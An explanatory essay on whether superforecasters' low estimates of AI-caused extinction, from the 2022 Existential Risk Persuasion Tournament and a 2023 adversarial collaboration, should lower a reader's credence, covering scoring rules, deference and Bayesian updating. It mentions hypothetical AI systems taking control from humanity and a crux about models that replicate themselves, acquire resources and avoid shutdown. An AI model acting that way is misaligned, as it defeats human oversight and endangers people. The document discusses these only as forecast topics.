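# Should superforecasters' low AI extinction estimates lower our credence in AI risk?

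## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It paid 169 people to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence (AI) and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, and to try to change one another's minds. Some were experts on these dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

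Many people hold estimates above both. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within about a century, a somewhat broader outcome than extinction. Whether the superforecasters' view should lower an estimate like Ord's, and by how much, depends partly on what superforecasters are good at and partly on how reliable their 0.38% figure is.

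### What a superforecaster is

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team recruited thousands of online volunteers. Each year it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them on teams together the following year.

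Accuracy here meant a low Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the original version of the score adds up the squared errors on the two possible answers, so it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives 80% to something that then happens is off by 0.2 on each answer and scores 0.08. Someone who says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens.

The questions were about things like foreign elections, the price of gold and whether protests would break out in some country, and ran for a year or two at most. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helped run the 2022 tournament, described this record in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said research supports the view that superforecasters stay accurate on such questions. But most of what researchers know about good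 forecasting comes from events whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Human extinction by 2100 is far outside both the time span and the range of probabilities on which superforecasters have shown their accuracy.

### How the tournament worked

Karger and Tetlock applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic had drawn attention to catastrophic risks, and people were widely quoting Ord's table of probabilities, though these were one person's guesses. Nobody had asked a large group the same carefully worded questions about several such risks.

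To find experts, the institute wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The institute took more AI specialists than specialists in other fields because more of its questions concerned AI. The experts had volunteered, so they weren't a random sample of their fields.

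The Forecasting Research Institute's publications give inconsistent participant counts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the institute's other posts reverse these figures, including the post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute's staff. The reversed figures can't be right, because the results table in Hadshar's post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

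About 30 of the experts who gave final answers on the main risks specialised in AI, 13 in nuclear weapons, and around 15 in existential risk generally. The "domain experts" are therefore a fairly small group that changes from question to question.

The tournament had four stages:

- Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
- Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise.
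- The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts were now arguing with each other.
- Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and updated if it found something new there.

At every stage, participants gave reasons for their forecasts. They wrote more than five million words of discussion on an online platform.

Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years. Extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024.

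### Payments, and the trouble with 2100

For the short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute could use ordinary incentives. It put money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to be divided using a proper scoring rule. Under such rules, which include the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved since. To encourage persuasion, the institute had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners cash prizes.

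None of this works for 2100. Few people will think harder today for a small bonus in 78 years, and nobody can be paid if humanity dies out. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 3% will get a Brier score of 0.0018, and one who said 0.38% will get about 0.00003. That difference is negligible on a scale that runs to 2, and it can't add up over a series of similar cases because there is only one history. A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly in this field and that good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

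The institute used reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, earning more the closer those predictions were. The idea is that the best way to guess the answer of a well-informed group whose forecasts you can't see is usually to work out the right answer yourself. How well this works depends heavily on the group. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that someone who had to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complicated question might just say 50%.

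The method has some experimental support. Karger and his co-authors split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them questions that would soon resolve. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another was paid for accuracy against the real outcome, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. It is unknown whether the result carries over to questions about 2100, because those outcomes can't be checked for decades, which is also why the method was needed.

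On long-run questions, the tournament paid participants for accurately guessing each other's forecasts, not for their own estimates of extinction. The institute mainly reported these unpaid estimates, including the 0.38% and the 3%, so Hadshar's description of the long-run forecasts as incentivised does not apply to them.

### The estimates

Hadshar gives these final medians for AI. The experts here are all AI specialists, with 30 answering on catastrophe and 29 on extinction.

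| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

All of these figures predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. They are also medians, so half of each group gave a higher number, and the median doesn't show how much higher.

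The specialists' median estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100, but the difference in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. Which measure matters depends on how the estimates are used. In a cost-benefit calculation that multiplies the probability of extinction by its cost, an eightfold gap in the probability produces an eightfold gap in the result. A government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below, say, 5% needs to know the absolute level of risk, and the two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of that line.

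For 2100, the median extinction estimate divided by the median catastrophe estimate is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI specialists. This suggests that the groups had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause human extinction, and disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen. The comparison is rough, because a group's two medians may come from different people.

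The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance and nuclear specialists gave it 8%, a much narrower gap than for AI. For nuclear extinction, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%, a small difference in percentage points but about as large a ratio as for AI. The institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear war than about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts did not give higher numbers for every risk.

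The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which accompanied the full report in July 2023, reports median estimates of the risk from all causes combined. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The expert figures pool specialists of every kind. People sometimes mistakenly quote the 1% and 6% as estimates of AI risk, as Karger does at one point in his interview.

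The superforecasters considered AI an important risk despite their low estimates. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

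Their estimate also depends on when they expect advanced AI. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the economy to a similar degree, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and gave 3% for extinction by 2200. The AI specialists raised their median for 2100 from 2% to 6%, and gave 7% for 2200. Someone confident that such AI will arrive within a few decades should therefore compare their own number with the superforecasters' 1% rather than their unconditional 0.225%.

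The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. Among the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists. If people who predict others well also predict the world well, this is evidence for the lower estimates. However, these groups contained only 16 superforecasters and 5 AI specialists. Superforecasters overall scored better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

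The other result comes from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside the tournament. Several hundred people gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' and specialists' medians. The institute then asked them again after showing them a list of known low probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike. Their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in follow-up work, which left the smallest probabilities off the list, several people chose the lowest number available. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. Superforecasters and specialists are more used to probabilities and would probably have changed their estimates less, but the institute had not tried the same thing on them.

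### Little movement after four months

The organisers had hoped that the two sides would converge, but they mostly did not. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *International Journal of Forecasting*) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute had said much the same in 2023, adding that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

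Extinction from AI is a partial exception. Between the private first round and the end of the tournament, the median estimate for 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters and from 6% to 3% among AI specialists. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. The superforecasters' median moved slightly away from the specialists' initial median, so the gap narrowed only because the specialists' median fell by more.

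Karger was wary of reading much into this change. It is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but the participants had been talking to each other for months, and he thought the news of the time might also have lowered the specialists' estimates. According to a commenter on the institute's 2023 announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Karger considered dropout a big problem for measuring how far opinion had shifted. He worried less about its effect on the final estimates, because the people who stayed had not changed their minds much.

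## Arguments about whose estimates deserve weight

Superforecasters and experts debated for months without settling the matter, so someone who knows less than either group has to decide how far to defer to one of them. Deferring here means moving one's probability toward another person's because of who that person is, without having judged their arguments.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" examines how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Laypeople usually can't assess the technical arguments, but they can look for indirect evidence, such as how many other experts agree with each, whether either has a bias, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thought track records might be the best of these, because people can often check a prediction they could never have made. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse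 happens on the day an astronomer predicted. People can't check forecasts of extinction by 2100 this way, and much of the argument is about whether other kinds of track record can substitute.

### The case for lowering a higher estimate

Researchers have measured superforecasters' accuracy but have rarely measured that of AI specialists. According to AI Impacts, the Good Judgment Project beat the official control group in its tournament by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%. It also did 25% or 30% better than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with access to classified information bet on outcomes.

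That last figure belongs to the project's best statistical method for combining forecasts, which drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as a few dozen superforecasters. People often cite the figure as proof that superforecasters beat experts, which the research consultancy Arb (2022) calls a misconception in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. The method gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%, and researchers singled it out after seeing how all the methods had done. A prediction market of the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the forecasters did notably worse. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

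Arb were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but found few studies that compared them with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. Matching experts without their training is impressive, but these results are a weaker reason to side with the superforecasters than the 30% figure seemed to be, and they come from short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation within the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

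Another argument for the lower number is that the experts were unusually worried to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. The high dropout rate among experts may have added to the skew. A commenter on the institute's announcement argued that spending months forecasting the end of the world is a stranger choice for an academic than for someone who already forecasts as a hobby, so the experts who stayed may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter proposed personality tests to check this but had no data.

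The meetup figure is hard to interpret, because people who study a danger and come to think it serious will also seek out others who agree. The figure also covers experts in every field, not just AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that selection could have worked in the opposite direction in both groups. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours on a forecasting exercise. Three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crosswords or read, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. He had little concern about selection among the experts, because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. But those surveys may have attracted the same sort of people, so the resemblance is only partly reassuring.

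Those who favour the lower number can also point out that participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates. This skill may be a sign of good judgment, because predicting what a well-informed opponent will conclude requires understanding their reasons.

Low estimates may go with high scores even if the people who give them know no more about AI than people who give high ones, because most people assume to some extent that others think as they do. If two people assume that superforecasters roughly agree with them, the one whose own estimate is 0.1% will be nearly right about the superforecasters' median, while the one at 20% will be far off. The tournament's organisers found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This suggests that those participants misunderstood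 the sceptics, but they could still be right about AI.

### The case for moving little

A forecaster asked about an election can start with the outside view, or how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust for the details. Advanced AI has few precedents, so knowledge of the subject may matter more. Arb thought that machine learning could well be a field where expertise helps, though they put only 40% confidence on this and on their resulting suggestion to look for competent AI researchers who are keen on forecasting. They argued that anyone predicting which abilities will emerge as developers train larger models needs to understand how performance has grown with scale so far.

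Technical knowledge covers only part of the question, however. For AI to kill everyone, it must become powerful enough, act against human interests, and overcome whatever governments and armies do to stop it. AI researchers have no special insight into the last of these. Forecasters with a good record on wars and elections may have some, but nobody has a track record on all three.

Some forecasters with good records gave higher estimates. Samotsvety, a small group that recruits people with strong results on public forecasting sites, published its estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was running. Eleven members estimated the chance that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend would take control from humanity by 2100. Their combined estimate was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happened before AI became capable of this (Samotsvety, 2022).

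Takeover and extinction are different outcomes, since an AI that seized power might leave people alive. But the 25% estimate for takeover and the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction can both be right only if no more than about 1.5% of takeovers lead to extinction by 2100. The lowest estimate from any Samotsvety member was 3%, which is higher than even the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe.

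The group's members had spent more time on AI than the tournament's superforecasters. Most had at least read or skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity, and the group had gone through it section by section in weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. This background may have made their forecasts better informed, though the report, which sets out the case for concern, may also have swayed them.

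Samotsvety also has selection problems. Some members joined through social connections, which tilted the group toward effective altruists. The five who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave a combined 14%, well below 25% but still far above the tournament superforecasters' medians for either extinction or catastrophe. Individual answers ran as high as 91.5%. One of the group's founders, Misha Yagudin, also co-wrote Arb's review, so the two sources are not fully independent. Still, the forecasts show that a strong short-run record does not by itself lead people to low estimates. Similarly, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that most of the standout performers in a 2023 forecasting contest gave higher AI risks than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that there were only a handful of these performers and that their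 own views may have led them to notice the pattern.

Some people who work on AI safety go further and give the superforecasters no weight at all. They see deference as a substitute for judging the arguments, which they have already done. Suppose a superforecaster's main reason is that new technologies have never wiped out humanity. A reader who already knows this, and thinks machines smarter than people are too different from past technologies for it to matter, learns little from hearing that 88 superforecasters find the reason convincing. But the two sides disagree about whether it is a good reason, so a reader who dismisses the superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI is relying on their own view of what good reasoning about AI looks like. They may have picked up that view from a community that mostly hears one side.

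### The case for giving neither number much weight

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on either group's estimates. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for AI extinction risk.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can also calculate a risk from theory. They estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid by combining records of thousands of small impacts with the physics of large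 ones, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which people might still trust if the forecaster had a good enough record.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's track record doesn't help us judge their estimates of very unlikely events. In it, one forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every smaller risk, perhaps by a factor of thousands. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exaggeration affects only one question in a hundred and barely worsens the second forecaster's score on each, so chance easily hides the difference. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. With the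 logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the same assumptions. A test made up entirely of events below 1% would need only about a thousand. Such a test would be difficult but conceivable, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his institute planned research on how well people forecast unlikely events. So far, nobody has shown that superforecasters can tell a 0.4% risk from a 4% one.

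The median estimates of extinction risk by 2100, 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, hide a great deal of disagreement within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of the experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. So at least a quarter of the experts were below the median superforecaster. Among the superforecasters, a quarter put the risk at 1% or more. Being an expert or a superforecaster evidently explains only some of the disagreement.

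How a question is asked can matter even more. The public's median for AI extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million when the Forecasting Research Institute listed rare events and asked for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages. If experts were equally suggestible, their 3% would be better evidence about the questionnaire than about AI. The effect on them was probably smaller, but a commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that it could still be very large. If both changes together cut the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, both groups would be less suggestible than the public, but all the published numbers would still be useless. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, suspected that the list of rare events had done more than the odds format, and the two discussed an experiment to separate the effects.

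The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging such numbers is useful. ("P(doom)" is a common nickname for someone's probability of an AI disaster.) He compares them to a mainframe computer company's projection of world demand for computing power. The projection might have been perfectly accurate, and the company would still have missed that the demand would be for laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a single probability of extinction does not show how the danger would arise or what might prevent it.

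Harford is more sympathetic to a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which has AI systems forecast smaller disasters as well as large ones. People can observe whether AI causes a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, and may learn something about the larger risks from those events. The systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

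Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the estimates but say that any weight should go to the superforecasters. They cite research in which trained forecasters beat domain experts, but Arb found little evidence on this comparison. They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want governments to restrict AI.

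That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but someone deciding what to believe has to consider errors in both directions. Doubt about everyone's numbers also doesn't make the risk small. A commenter asked how the essay could so confidently call restrictions on AI development unnecessary if nobody could estimate the danger. A reader who accepts the essay's criticism of these estimates also has reason to be less confident in their own 10%, since it came from the same kind of guesswork.

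### What the positions imply for a reader at 10%

Suppose a reader gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and then learns that the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The simplest response is to average the two, which gives 5.2%. Another is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is close to how Samotsvety combined its members' forecasts. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the reader's odds are 0.111 and the superforecasters' are 0.0038. The average of their logarithms corresponds to odds of 0.0206, or a probability of 2.0%. This method gives a lower result because it works with the ratio between the odds, and the reader's odds are about 29 times the superforecasters'.

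Both methods give the superforecasters as much weight as the reader, without any argument for doing so. Bayes' rule makes the reader supply one:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the low report if extinction is coming ÷ chance of the low report if it is not)

The prior odds are the reader's odds before hearing the report, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The ratio in brackets measures how much the report should change the odds.

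| How likely the low report is if extinction is coming, compared with if it is not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
| Half as likely | 5.3% |
| One tenth as likely | 1.1% |

For this reader, taking a plain average is equivalent to using a ratio of about 1/2, and averaging the log-odds is equivalent to using one a little under 1/5. Reaching 0.38% would require a ratio of about 1/29.

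People who disagree about deference disagree about this ratio. Someone who thinks that superforecasters in 2022 would have given a tiny number whether or not AI was going to cause extinction, because they knew little about AI and trusted the outside view, should choose a ratio close to 1. Someone who thinks that careful generalists who spent months on the question would probably have noticed the danger and given several percent if AI were going to kill everyone this century should choose a much lower ratio. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also pushes the ratio toward 1, since an estimate that is mostly guesswork is about as likely in either case.

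The 88 superforecasters provide less evidence than 88 independent forecasters would, because they read the same material, use similar methods and talk to one another. If each had supplied a separate piece of very weak evidence, with a ratio of 0.95, the combined ratio would be 0.95^88, or about 1/91, and the reader's estimate would fall to 0.12%. Goldman argued more generally that extra people who agree add evidence only to the extent that they reached their view with some independence.

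The two numbers also need to refer to the same thing to be comparable. Ord's 10%, for example, is for a broader outcome than extinction, so part of the gap between his number and the superforecasters' is a difference in definition. Even the AI specialists, whom critics suspect of being too worried, gave a median of 3% for extinction. A reader who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and trusts only the specialists still has some reason to lower that estimate.

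When Rodriguez and Harris asked Karger which group to trust, he declined to choose. He said the results had not much affected his own beliefs about the risks, and he warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He advised trying both numbers in any decision that depends on them. If the decision is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, it doesn't matter which group is right. The choice of forecasts made a large difference to the results in the economist Matt Clancy's work on whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers. In such cases, Karger said, people should be less confident in their conclusions.

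## Why long debate did not close the gap

The 2022 tournament ran for four months, but some participants say the two sides hardly debated AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He admitted he had come unprepared to argue the point, because he had half forgotten that intelligent people held that view. A sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial knowledge of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments. Another participant, commenting on a 2023 post by Joe Carlsmith, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, said their group had barely argued at all.

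If shallow debate explains the gap, a longer and better-informed debate should narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

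### The 2023 experiment

The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The institute found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The useful evidence from the project is how little the gap between the groups changed. The initial gap doesn't measure how far superforecasters and experts disagree in general, because the institute chose participants for their disagreement.

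The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and met members of the other group for one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

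The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. So the debate explains only part of an already small change. One participant did cite a reason closer to the arguments, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

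### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups said that killing every human is hard, that extinction would need many things to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's arguments about as well, naming the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, the speed of recent progress and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

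Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because someone can summarise an argument correctly without having thought hard about whether it is true. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the experiment as the sceptics. But the experiment counts heavily against the idea that superforecasters give low estimates only because nobody has explained the danger to them. These sceptics could explain it themselves, and half of them still put the risk at 0.12% or less.

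### Whether events before 2030 would settle it

Perhaps the two groups disagreed about what AI would do in the next few years, and would agree about 2100 once they saw what happened. To test this, the institute looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into forecasting questions, and for each one asked how likely the event was and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

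It then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. For example, a concerned participant might put the risk at 25% and give some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They would lower their estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these two estimates average 25%. The average has to match the current estimate, because anyone who expects to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

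The institute used a logarithmic version of the measure, since going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%. Its figures match a standard formula for uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. With logarithms to base 10, the participant's uncertainty at 25% is 0.244. After the crux resolves, it will be 0.101 or 0.264, depending on the answer, with a weighted average of 0.232. The value of information is the difference, about 0.013. An infallible oracle on whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.244, so this crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. For the median concerned participant, the best question in the set was also about 5% as informative. For the median sceptic, the best question reached 9.5%, though a sceptic at 0.1% has much less uncertainty to remove.

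Before the groups considered any particular event, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
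| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster from 2022 puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to controlling advanced AI | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

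Economic growth of 4% would not have changed the median estimate in either group, although people often argue about AI's effect on growth. Each group's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics would become much more worried if other superforecasters did, but the median sceptic would not react at all if well-known safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of what evidence had turned up by 2030. Even so, after two months together, each group still trusted its own side's judgment far more.

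The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have three abilities. These are devising effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquiring resources effectively, and avoiding deactivation when operating "in the wild". A model needs all three, so one that could copy itself but not obtain money or computers would not count. It does not need to have done any of these things outside a test.

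Learning the answer would, on average, barely narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9% (both names are pseudonyms). If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael 31.5%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds gives a combined chance of 22%, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that it would fall by about 5%, and took 5% off the original gap.

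Different expectations about this crux explain very little of the gap. If Yael accepted Blake's 15% and changed nothing else, Yael's estimate would fall only to 21.1%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what would happen afterwards. Most of the expected narrowing comes from evaluators not finding these abilities and the concerned group becoming less worried, which nobody can confirm until the end of 2030.

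Participants didn't even agree on whether such a finding would be bad news. Some concerned participants said it would reassure them, since it would show that evaluators can catch dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic said a model might barely pass, and that a pass would push people to improve their safeguards.

All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and there are signs that they don't. The institute twice asked the concerned group about two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. Their median risk if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour, so the same event went from greatly raising their estimate to lowering it. Concerned participants also often expected particular government policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some then lowered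 their estimates substantially because governments were paying more attention.

A single crux may also be too small a test, because several surprises together could change people's forecasts much more than any one alone. Participants did not forecast combinations of events. The institute's conditional-trees study (2024) addressed a related problem by asking AI experts to build a tree of events, with the probability at each branch depending on earlier events. The aim was to find the sequence of questions most informative about AI risk.

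### Agreement about the long run

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed mainly about when AI might do severe harm, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Their estimates of the chance of such harm within the next thousand years were similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

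| Period in which AI does severe harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

(The rows are separate medians, so they need not add up to the totals.)

A reader whose 10% covers any severe harm from AI this century is therefore close to the sceptics, even though the institute picked them for their low estimates, but a reader whose 10% refers to extinction is not. The median chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics. The medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were also far apart, at 32% and 1%, so the two groups disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

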